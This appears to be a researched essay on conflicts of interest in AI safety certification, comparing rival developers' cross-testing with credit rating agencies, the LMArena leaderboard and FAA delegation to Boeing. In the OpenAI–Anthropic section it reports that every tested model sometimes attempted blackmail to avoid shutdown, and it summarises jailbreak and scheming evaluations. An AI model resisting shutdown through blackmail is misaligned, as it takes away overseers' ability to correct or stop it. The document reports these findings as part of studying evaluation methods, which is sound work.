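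An AI developer that joined a certifying body would face the same rules, but a false fail would be hard to prove. Hydrolevel won because James eventually testified about a meeting, and the Court noted that nobody was challenging a good-faith interpretation reasonably based on safety. A developer's testers could sincerely misread borderline results without any such meeting, leaving a court little evidence.

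### An experiment with competing reviewers

*Peer Review and Competition in the Art Exhibition Game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) studied judges who compete with the people they judge. Participants in a laboratory made images on a computer, submitted them to one of three exhibitions and reviewed one another's work. In some sessions, each accepted image earned a fixed reward. In others, artists accepted by the same exhibition shared a prize, so a reviewer could gain by rejecting others' images.

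Competition made the images more varied and innovative, but it also led to more unfair reviews and less agreement among reviewers. Reviewers rejected more work without raising the average quality of what they accepted, because they also rejected more of the good images. The researchers checked this against 23,627 ratings from people online who had no stake in the game.

Judging art is a poor proxy for judging the danger of a frontier model, and a developer's testers have professional standards that players in a game lack. Still, the result reflects worse on competing judges than the worked example does, because there the developer that gained from failing its rivals at least caught more unsafe systems. If competition makes judgements noisier as well as harsher, the extra refusals may harm the public without making it any safer.

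### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, and both published the results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already on sale. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models because they would have interfered with the tests.

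OpenAI wrote that it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", because it knew its own models better and had different access to them. Its descriptions of the tests show which way several were skewed.

| OpenAI's test | Result | Effect of the design |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly | OpenAI left out a type of instruction that Claude models lack |
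| Obeying the operator when a user pushes back | Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 | Human testers had found the attacks by working on OpenAI's models, which favoured Claude |
| Resisting jailbreaks (tricks to get forbidden content), with 60 questions in about 20 variations each | Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini | OpenAI's own content policies guided the choice of questions, and its automatic grader wrongly marked Claude down more often |
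| Answering factual questions without web access | Claude models refused up to 70% of questions, while o3 answered more and made more errors | The ranking depends on how much worse an error is than a refusal |
| Scheming, such as lying about a task, in 13 scenarios run 100 times each | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates | Almost all the scenarios targeted OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, which probably favoured Claude |

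A certifier that used these tests would have inherited all these biases, some of which favoured the competitor. The danger is clearest in the jailbreak test, where OpenAI's researchers read many of the supposed failures and concluded that most of Claude's apparent deficit against o3 and o4-mini came from grading errors. In one case, a landlord asked for help hiding discrimination against tenants. Opus 4 answered with lawful screening criteria and a reminder of fair housing law, and the grader counted this as a failure. A less patient tester, or one with less goodwill towards a rival, could have published the raw scores without lying.

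On the factual questions, the choice of scoring rule can decide which model wins. On one set of these questions, OpenAI found that o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of correct to incorrect answers, although the Claude models refused far more often. Suppose two models are each right on half of the questions they answer, but one answers 30 questions out of 100 and the other answers 95. If a correct answer adds one point and an error subtracts half a point, the model that answers more questions wins by about 24 points to 8. If an error subtracts two points, the model that answers fewer wins with −15 against about −48. A developer can sincerely prefer the rule that favors its own model, since it probably built the model with that preference in mind.

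According to a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Anthropic used Claude-based agents to stage thousands of conversations and relied heavily on Claude models to summarise and score them. Its researchers acknowledged that this could introduce bias, and that most of the tests did not follow OpenAI's recommended way of connecting to its models, which may have put the reasoning models at a disadvantage.

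Even so, Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4 on most of the dimensions it examined. Its complaints about o3 were minor, such as inappropriate refusals in about 4% of extreme test cases, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. It was more critical of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which were much more willing than Claude or o3 to help simulated users with drug synthesis, bioweapons and terrorist attacks. Every model tested, including Claude, sometimes attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down when given a clear opportunity and a strong motive.

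By the reasoning of the previous section, a finding against the tester's own interest deserves extra weight. Two examples are Anthropic's praise for o3 and OpenAI's decision to discount most of Claude's jailbreak deficit. The companies' results also partly agreed. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* notes that both companies found reasoning models resistant to jailbreaks and general chat models like GPT-4.1 more open to misuse.

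This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about certification. Neither company could keep the other's model off the market. Both knew they were about to publish reports on each other's models, which gave them a good reason to be courteous. The stakes were also lower because OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the reports came out and could answer several criticisms by pointing to it.

### The second agreement that failed

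The companies tried to arrange something more formal in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* revealed the negotiations in September. According to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that story, the agreement would have been legally binding. Each company would have tested the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and each promised not to keep the other's data. Ehsan, who relies on a news podcast, writes that the talks reached the contract stage before the companies dropped the deal for unknown reasons.

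The proposed terms would have protected each side's plans but reduced safety, because testing would have started only once a model was on sale. Trust between the two companies was limited even during the first exercise. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that in August 2025 Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools over an alleged breach of its terms of service.

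Ehsan suspects that lawyers would object to the paper trail. Elon Musk, who has suggested a similar plan for cross-testing, said that if a company released a model after a rival had raised a red flag, "the liability in that case would be enormous". This would make true warnings hard to ignore, which is presumably what Musk wants, but it would also make false warnings expensive. A developer that received a rival's letter about a doubtful danger could have to choose between delaying a safe product and releasing it, knowing that future plaintiffs could use the letter as evidence. M&M did its damage with a similar letter. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months", although Microsoft is hardly neutral, since it owns about 27% of OpenAI and has invested in Anthropic.

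Antitrust law may also make companies hesitate, though they disagree about how much it should. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including one in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that coordinating on the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver. OpenAI's policy chief thought the company's talks with Anthropic and Google needed no exemption, and compared joint safety work to cooperation among airlines and aircraft makers, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Anthropic、谷歌Deepmind展开合作，共同研究AI安全措施* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. He may well be right about sharing test results, which is different from agreeing to slow development.

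### When a rival's weak safeguards excuse one's own

Developers already judge their rivals' safety in private, and some have policies that give them an incentive to judge harshly. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined the thirteen safety frameworks that companies had published by October 2025. They found explicit or implicit references to risk relative to competitors' models in at least six, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Under such a framework, a company might lower its safeguards because a rival had released a similarly capable model with weaker ones.

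The wording varied widely. Anthropic's May 2025 policy let it lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without "equivalent" safeguards, but Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate. Its original 2023 policy had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency". OpenAI's April 2025 framework let it adjust its requirements if this did "not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but removed the line in September. It kept a narrower provision that it might relax security against theft for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were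 vaguer. Meta, for example, asked whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

The argument for these clauses has some merit. If anyone can already get dangerous help from one model, a second company may achieve little by refusing to give it, while bearing all the disadvantages of caution. But Williams and colleagues point out that before relying on this argument, a company must establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not add to the total risk. This is difficult because rivals keep some safeguards secret, and companies struggle to measure even their own models. Some harms, such as those from bad health advice, also grow with the number of users, so a second lax company makes them worse.

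The more rivals a company watches, the more likely it is to wrongly conclude that at least one has safeguards that are too weak, and one such finding is enough to provide an excuse. If it has a 10% chance of making this mistake about any given competitor, and its errors are independent, then with five competitors the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards above its rival's is a real restraint, but it works only if companies measure each other's safeguards accurately. Suppose two developers both have safeguards worth 90 on some scale, each underestimates the other's by 10, and each is content to stay 2 points above its estimate. The first developer sees 80 and drops to 82. The second then sees 72 and drops to 74. The first sees 64 and drops to 66. Each has kept its promise, as far as it knows. Williams and colleagues draw a comparison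 with aviation, where it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

A developer-certifier with such a clause would have a second reason to judge a rival harshly. Keeping the rival's model off the market would help it win the rival's customers, but it could relax its own safeguards only if the model stayed on sale and was thought to be unsafe. The clause is therefore most tempting when the certifier can publish a damning opinion but cannot stop a release, which is roughly the position of AI developers today. These frameworks change often, so a regulator that appoints a developer as a tester would need to read the version in force and could require the developer to give up the clause.

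### Warnings about Chinese open-weight models

Suspicion that a developer's safety warnings serve its own sales is strongest when its rivals are cheap. Several Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) observes that big US developers are warning of the risks just as these models erode their commercial advantage, and asks whether legislation may be a convenient way to control the market.

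Amodei said on the ChinaTalk podcast in February 2025 that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had done worse than any other model Anthropic had tested at withholding rare information about biological weapons, though he did not think it was dangerous yet. Anthropic sells a competing product, and listeners could not inspect the test.

There are good reasons for concern that have nothing to do with sales. Users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it once people have copies. The US government's testing centre reached a similar view of DeepSeek later that year. Its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) found that the company's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The centre sells no models, but it answers to a government that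 wants American companies to win.

The warnings can be both self-interested and true. Nobody has to take a competitor's word for them, because an evaluator in any country can download the same weights and repeat the test. Judging whether the remedy fits the danger is harder. Evidence that one model lacks safeguards would support restrictions on that model, or on any model that fails the same test, but not a rule against Chinese or open-weight models in general, which is the kind of rule that would help American sellers most.

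### Finding a fault and issuing the verdict

Competitors do have a great advantage as testers, because they want to find problems. A developer's own staff may stop looking when a model seems ready, and a paid evaluator may hope for another contract. OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* describes the 2025 exercise as an attempt to expose blind spots in each company's internal tests. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder, thinks such work matters more as AI becomes more consequential. OpenAI reported that Anthropic had tried scenarios outside OpenAI's usual priorities, including whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior".

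A hostile tester's motives matter little if others can check the fault it reports. For example, if a rival reports that a certain prompt makes a model explain how to build a weapon, a neutral evaluator can enter the prompt and read the answer.

The same eagerness makes a rival a poor judge of how serious a fault is. Suppose two models each give a dangerous answer once in every thousand attempts. A developer that tries its competitor's model 1,000 times and its own 100 times has a 63% chance of finding at least one such answer from the competitor's model and about a 10% chance from its own. It could then truthfully report that it found a dangerous flaw in the competitor's model and none in its own, although the two are equally safe. Somebody without a product in the market has to decide how many attempts each model gets and how many failures are too many.

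## Leniency towards established companies, and what credit ratings show

A certifier may be too lenient with an established company that pays its fees, owns part of it or supplies something it needs. The best evidence comes from credit rating, because private agencies have graded borrowers for more than a century and researchers can compare the grades with whether the borrowers later repaid their debts.

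### How credit rating works, and who pays for it

A company or government that borrows by selling bonds is called an issuer. A rating agency estimates how likely the issuer is to default, or fail to repay on time, and expresses this as a letter grade. Grades from AAA, the best, down to BBB− count as investment grade, and anything lower is speculative, or "junk". Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business. Their grades work much like certificates. Becker and Milbourn (2011) point out in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that many pension funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds, and that the rules for banks and insurers also depend on ratings. A better grade also lets the issuer borrow at a lower interest rate.

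All three rating agencies started by selling printed information to investors, according to Demos, an American think tank. John Moody, for example, published a guide to railway securities in 1909. After the bank failures of the early 1930s, regulators gradually wrote ratings into their rules. Moody's started charging issuers in 1970 and S&P followed in July 1974, perhaps because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share one subscription. Since then, issuers have paid for most ratings, which investors read for free.

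For four years, issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' grades for the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave the higher grades before July 1974, when S&P also began charging issuers. S&P's grades then rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the economy cannot explain this, because it would have lifted both agencies' grades.

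The average rise was small, about 20% of a rating category. It saved a typical issuer roughly 0.1 percentage points of interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. But S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, where a conflict of interest should have the most effect.

A more charitable explanation is that issuers may tell an agency more when they pay it, so the higher grades could reflect good news that S&P had previously lacked. Some evidence supports this, since agencies that charged issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default after the switch. Payment may have led to both better information and slightly more generous grades.

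Charging investors does not fully remove the conflict of interest either, because investors also have preferences about ratings. A fund that already owns a bond would rather not see its rating fall. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants slanted their ratings towards the position of the investor who was paying. They slanted them less when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could be expected to scrutinise the result.

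### Shopping for the best rating

An issuer that can choose its agency can get an inflated rating even if every agency is honest. In the earlier worked example, a neutral certifier wrongly passes 16% of unsafe systems. If the developer of an unsafe system needs only one pass and can approach three such certifiers with independent errors, its chance of getting one is 1 − 0.84³, or about 40%. Real certifiers tend to make similar mistakes, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 16%.

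Ratings shopping also pressures agencies to stop being honest, because strict ones lose business. Americans for Financial Reform (2009), a campaign group, quotes a former Moody's manager who ran the American unit for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities built from other debts, often mortgages. Managers received regular emails about their market share and had to explain any deal they had missed. The manager was able to refuse one especially questionable deal, but the banker went to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

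In October 2007 the chief executive of Moody's, Raymond McDaniel, warned its board that unchecked competition of this kind could put the whole financial system at risk. He described safeguards meant to stop teams from winning business by lowering standards, but said they did not solve the problem. He also admitted that bankers, issuers and investors were constantly pitching to his analysts, and that "sometimes we drink the Kool-Aid".

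### Large clients and the mortgage boom

A client that brings twenty deals a year has more influence than one that brings a single deal, since an agency that refuses it once may lose the other nineteen. Jie He, Jun Qian and Philip Strahan looked for this effect in mortgage-backed securities, which pay investors from a pool of home loans. They found that during the boom of 2004 to 2006, investors demanded higher yields on securities from large issuers than on similar ones from small issuers. The prices of the large issuers' securities also fell further afterwards. Investors had apparently suspected, correctly, that the agencies were more lenient with large clients. Jiang and colleagues regard these results as consistent with their own findings about the 1970s.

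The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee heard that the three agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly because of complex products like these. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a staff report from the official US inquiry into the 2008 crash, states that Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of residential mortgage securities between 2000 and 2007. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Moody's Faulted for Chasing Market Share* (2010) reported that the inquiry's chairman called the company "a Triple-A factory" and noted that it had given its top grade to 9,029 mortgage securities in 2006. By comparison, only six private-sector companies in the United States had a triple-A rating in early 2010.

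Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the three credit rating agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown". It blamed the drive for market share and pressure from the firms that paid for ratings, but also flawed computer models, too few staff and weak public oversight. Conflicts of interest were therefore one cause among several, and an agency without them that used the same models might have made many of the same mistakes.

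The ratings may also have been less bad than the downgrades suggest. NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* summarises work by Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig, who followed the payments on private mortgage securities until December 2013. Total losses came to about 6.5% of the securities' value before the crisis, and AAA subprime securities did well compared with other parts of the market. These findings count against the idea that the grades were worthless, but they are a weak defence of the ratings, because investors expect an AAA bond to lose almost nothing and the study left out the CDOs that banks built from these securities.

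### Favouring the owners' other companies

The closest parallel to AI may be a credit rating agency that rates companies in which its own shareholders have invested. Moody's became a separate listed company in October 2000. From 2001 to 2010, the investment firms Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together held about 23.5% of it. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, asked whether Moody's gave generous ratings to companies that made up a significant part of either firm's portfolio.

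They compared Moody's and S&P's first ratings on 9,550 new bonds. For bonds from the connected companies, Moody's grades were 0.467 notches higher than S&P's on average, where a notch is the smallest step on the scale, such as from A to A+. They estimate that a full notch saves the issuer of an average bond about $400,000 a year in interest. The gap was wider when the owner had a larger stake in the company or had held it for longer, and when the bond was close to the line between investment grade and junk, where a better grade is worth most. Moody's also took 71 days longer than S&P to downgrade connected bonds when both agencies eventually made the same change, but it was no faster or slower than S&P to upgrade them.

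Kedia and colleagues tested two innocent explanations and found evidence against both. One was that Berkshire simply picks sound companies that happen to score well under Moody's methods, but Moody's had not favoured the same companies before it became a listed company. The other was that Moody's had learned more about these companies through its owners. If it had, its higher ratings should have predicted fewer defaults and its rating changes should have moved the market more, but neither happened.

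It is less clear how the influence worked. Nobody has produced an instruction from Buffett, and none was needed, since the large holdings were public. Moody's told the Financial Times that any overlap in ownership had "absolutely no bearing" on its ratings and that it kept its analysts separate from its commercial side. The published version of the study, *Large shareholders and credit ratings* (2017), found the same pattern when it compared Moody's with Fitch, but only weak evidence that S&P favoured the owners of its parent company, McGraw-Hill. A later preprint, *Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls*, estimated what the ratings of Berkshire's companies would have been without the listing, and also concluded that Moody's had inflated the actual ratings.

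The listing may also have made Moody's more lenient towards issuers in general. *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* (2014), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, found that Moody's became more favourable to issuers than S&P once it had outside shareholders to satisfy. If that is right, the owners' portfolio companies received extra leniency on top of a general loosening of standards.

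American regulators had foreseen the danger in 1984, when Security Pacific Bank wanted to buy Duff & Phelps, then the fourth-largest rating agency. The Federal Reserve discouraged the purchase by ruling that Duff & Phelps would have to stop issuing public ratings, because the bank would in effect be rating its own borrowers. The European Union later considered barring agencies from rating the securities of any shareholder that owned 10% or more of the agency. On its own, that rule would have missed most of the problem at Moody's, because the favoured bonds came from companies the shareholders had invested in, not from the shareholders themselves.

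### Where reputation restrained the agencies

The damage seems to have been limited in ordinary corporate bonds. The biases that Jiang and Kedia found were less than half a step on either scale, and researchers needed careful comparisons to detect them. Reputation should also matter most in this market, because companies publish accounts, investors know the business and an inaccurate rating eventually becomes obvious. S&P told an analyst in 2007 that "reputation is more important than revenues".

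Fitch's growth is a test of this claim. In a typical industry, it issued fewer than one in ten corporate ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, and it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn found that where Fitch grew, Moody's and S&P gave higher grades, and those grades became a poorer guide to both bond prices and default. Many politicians had expected a third agency to make the other two more careful. In one comparison, companies with junk ratings were 7.7 times as likely as those with investment-grade ratings to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

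One explanation Becker and Milbourn offer is that a new competitor reduces the future profits an agency can expect from a good reputation, which gives it less reason to stay honest. In the simple model from earlier, if the value of a certifier's reputation falls from ten times the gain from a slanted verdict to three times, the chance of getting caught has to rise from 10% to 33% to keep the certifier honest. If this explanation is right, reputation did restrain Moody's and S&P, but partly because they had the market nearly to themselves.

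The finding is disputed, because Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that were changing in ways that also affected ratings. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) corrected for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. That would be more encouraging about reputation as a safeguard, since it suggests that the agencies did not inflate corporate ratings even when a competitor was taking their business. Becker and Milbourn had run several checks of their own, including one that used only Fitch's 1995 market shares to predict its later growth. The two results are hard to reconcile, and relying heavily on either would be unwise.

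An AI certifier looks more like an agency rating mortgage securities than one rating corporate bonds. The products are new and complicated, a few large clients bring in most of the business, and there is little history to check a grade against.

### What the reforms after 2008 changed

According to GAO, the congressional audit office, Congress had already put the agencies under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in a 2006 law, but by then the mortgage boom was nearly over. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 went further by creating an SEC office to inspect the agencies every year and requiring federal regulators to remove references to ratings from their own rules, so that fewer investors would have to rely on them. The act did little to stop issuers from paying the agencies that rate them, as Insurance Journal (2011) noted in its report on a two-year Senate investigation.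 The investigators wanted the SEC to rank agencies by the accuracy of their ratings.

In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment from Al Franken, a Minnesota Democrat, that would have ended rating shopping for structured securities, the products that had gone most wrong. The issuer would still have paid for the rating, but a board would have chosen the agency for each new security. The final Act instead ordered the SEC to study the idea and to adopt it unless something else would work better. SEC staff published the study in December 2012 and held a public discussion in May 2013, but the SEC did not create an assignment system. So nobody knows how well it would have worked for ratings, although a trial with pollution auditors in India gives some reason for hope.

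Issuers still choose and pay for most ratings. Smaller agencies have taken a large share of the business of rating mortgage securities from the big three, which helps newcomers but also gives issuers more agencies to shop among for a favorable rating. Some evidence suggests that supervision helps. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016 and found that a smaller agency, DBRS, seemed to use lenient ratings to gain business, but that stronger regulatory pressure weakened any such tendency.

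### Investment, cloud and chip ties among AI developers

Leading AI developers are tied together much more closely than a rating agency and its clients. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, sells it computing, and builds its own models. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Amazon and Google are large investors in Anthropic and develop competing models. In October 2025, Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's AI chips. That same month, OpenAI obtained the right to acquire up to 160 million shares in the chip maker AMD if it bought enough AMD chips, and in November OpenAI agreed to spend $38 billion on Amazon's cloud over seven years.

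Each kind of tie could make a certifier more lenient. An investor that refused to certify its partner's model would reduce the value of its own stake in the partner, and a cloud provider would lose some sales of the computing used to run the model. A developer could also be lenient towards its investors and suppliers. If Anthropic had to judge a Google model, it would be judging a company that supplies its chips and owns part of it, much as Moody's judged companies that mattered to its owners. Nobody appears to have shown that any of these ties has changed a safety finding, but few findings so far have mattered enough commercially to be worth changing.

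The analogy with credit rating fails in one important respect, because Moody's does not issue bonds in competition with the companies it rates and so gains no customers when it gives one a bad grade. A developer that certifies its competitors might gain customers this way. Its shares in a company can therefore give it a reason to be lenient while its own products give it a reason to be harsh, as the previous section described.

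In general, the motive for leniency is stronger when the certifier's ownership share in a partner is larger than the share of the partner's lost profit that the certifier would capture by failing its model. Suppose that a failure would cost the partner $100 million in profit, and that $20 million of this would go to the certifier as customers switched to its own product. If the certifier owns 27% of the partner, it loses $27 million on its shares and gains $20 million in profit from new customers, so it does better when the partner passes. If it owns 10%, it loses only $10 million on its shares, so it does better when the partner fails. Other business with the partner can change this result. If the certifier with the 10% stake also earns $15 million from selling the partner computing for that model, a failure costs it $25 million in all, and it again does better when the partner passes.

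This makes bias in a developer's verdicts harder to correct for than bias in an agency's. Investors who know that issuers pay for ratings can assume that most ratings are somewhat generous. A developer that judges five companies could be generous to two and severe to three, and readers would have to know its shareholdings, its supply contracts and where customers were likely to move to tell which companies it had favored.

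The bias would also be much harder to prove in AI. Kedia and her colleagues had ratings from two agencies for the same thousands of bonds. No comparable data exist for frontier models, so a bias of half a notch, which cost bond investors money, would probably go undetected.

### A public ranking that favoured large companies

Favouritism can occur without fees or shareholdings. Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a public ranking of AI models that grew out of an academic project. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical formula turns millions of these votes into a score for each model. Customers, journalists and investors follow the scores, although they measure people's preferences rather than safety.

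*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million contests involving 243 models from 42 providers and found that some companies could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. Between January and March 2025, Meta had 27 private versions on the main ranking and Google had 10. The small company Reka had one, and no academic laboratory had any.

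Testing many versions raises a score for the same reason that shopping raises a rating. An Arena score typically has a margin of error of about plus or minus 20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10. If a company entered 27 identical copies of one model, the highest-scoring copy would score about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale with two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four models from other companies or laboratories between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Their simulation is weaker evidence than these live tests because they report an advantage of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

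The large companies also got more data. The Arena's operators decide how often each model appears, and a single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, while no Reka model exceeded 3.3%. The researchers estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data from the ranking, while 83 open-weight models shared less than a third. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in one model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. A company could therefore climb the ranking by training its model on what voters like, without building a better model.

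Most of the lead researchers work for Cohere, which sells its own models and had entered several in the Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of those models seldom appeared in contests. They disclose all this, and their co-authors include researchers from Princeton, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but readers who are wary of competitors as judges have the same reason for caution here.

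LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors and misleading statements. It pointed out that it had publicly described its testing of unreleased models since March 2024, and that every provider was welcome to submit more models. In its view, a provider that chose to submit fewer was not treated unfairly. It also argued that it would make no sense to publish scores for models that nobody else could use.

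The first point weakens the claim that the practice was secret. But an open invitation mainly helps companies that can afford to build dozens of versions, and the last argument does not address the statistical problem. LMArena could keep unreleased models anonymous and still state how many versions a company tried before publishing its best one. Singh and colleagues propose limiting private versions to, for example, three at a time and making every score permanent.

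They suggest that the problems may have emerged gradually, as the organisers made one concession after another to large providers. They do not accuse the organisers of selling influence. For a certifier, such gradual concessions are a more realistic danger than bribery. Large companies release more models, provide better technical access and attract more public interest, so an organisation that tries to be useful will tend to arrange its work around them.

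### Standards that only large companies can easily meet

A standard can favour established companies even if the certifier applies it equally to everyone, partly because many compliance costs do not depend on a company's size. One evaluator told Axios that the market price of an unpublished software flaw is $50,000 to $100,000. At that price, a standard that required every developer to test its model against 50 such flaws would cost each one $2.5 million to $5 million. The upper figure is 0.05% of annual revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales, but 50% for a start-up with $10 million.

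Standards can also assume a particular kind of organisation. A large company probably has most of the controls and committees that the White House accord asks for, while a laboratory with thirty employees would have to create them. A rule that developers must monitor how people use a model suits companies that run their models on their own servers, but a developer of open-weight models cannot comply once people have downloaded the weights. There may be good safety reasons for such a rule, but companies that sell access to closed models would gain from it even if there were none.

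An official standard can also protect the organisations that do the judging, as credit rating shows. The SEC recognises certain agencies, and many financial rules used to count only their ratings. Kedia and colleagues cite IBCA, a British agency known for rating banks, which reportedly sought full recognition from 1988 until it merged with Fitch in 1997. Investors had little reason to read an unrecognised agency's ratings, and issuers had little reason to pay for them. The OECD adds that investors get used to one scale and that learning another takes effort. A safety test written by a few leading developers could become entrenched in the same way, even if someone designed a better one.

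Some lawmakers have exempted small companies from certain rules. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies several of its duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This spares start-ups much of the paperwork, but a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue. A start-up that trains a model that could help someone build a weapon needs the same tests as Google. If a regulator wants both safety and new competitors, someone other than the start-up may have to pay for part of the testing.

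## Certifying oneself, and what delegated aircraft certification shows

A developer that judges its own system has a bigger stake in the result than any investor or supplier, because it keeps all the profit if the system passes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has used delegated certification for more than fifty years, letting a manufacturer's own staff approve parts of its product on the agency's behalf. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed an agency like the FAA for AI, but manufacturers do most of the FAA's certification work.

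### How manufacturers came to act for the FAA

Before airlines can fly a new design, its maker has to show that it complies with the safety rules, and someone acting for the FAA has to agree. Congress lets the FAA delegate that approval to qualified private individuals. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA delegates because it has limited staff and because the manufacturers' engineers know their products best. The FAA has relied more on those engineers as aircraft have become more complex. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

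Under the older system, the FAA itself appointed each representative. Many worked for manufacturers, but each dealt regularly with a named contact at the agency. In 2005 the FAA created a system called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which took full effect four years later. Under ODA, the FAA authorised the company, and an experienced company could choose its own representatives with little FAA involvement.

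Boeing appointed and managed about 1,500 representatives who did certification work on the FAA's behalf. It also placed managers and advisers between them and the FAA's engineers, partly to reduce the number of questions that reached the agency. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 employees, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. Boeing had more than 60 representatives for every engineer in that office.

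The FAA meant to delegate certification of familiar, low-risk designs and handle safety-critical or novel ones itself. The manufacturer's description of each new system therefore mattered a great deal, because the FAA would give less attention to a system that sounded routine.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later another crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down until the pilots lost control.

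Democratic staff wrote the House committee's report after an 18-month investigation, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that the committee's Republicans called it "partisan". But an international panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities had already reached similar conclusions about the certification in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The House report draws on the panel's findings, so the two are not fully independent.

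Boeing added the MCAS software to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's engines, which were larger and positioned differently from those on the previous 737, made it less stable in some conditions. MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

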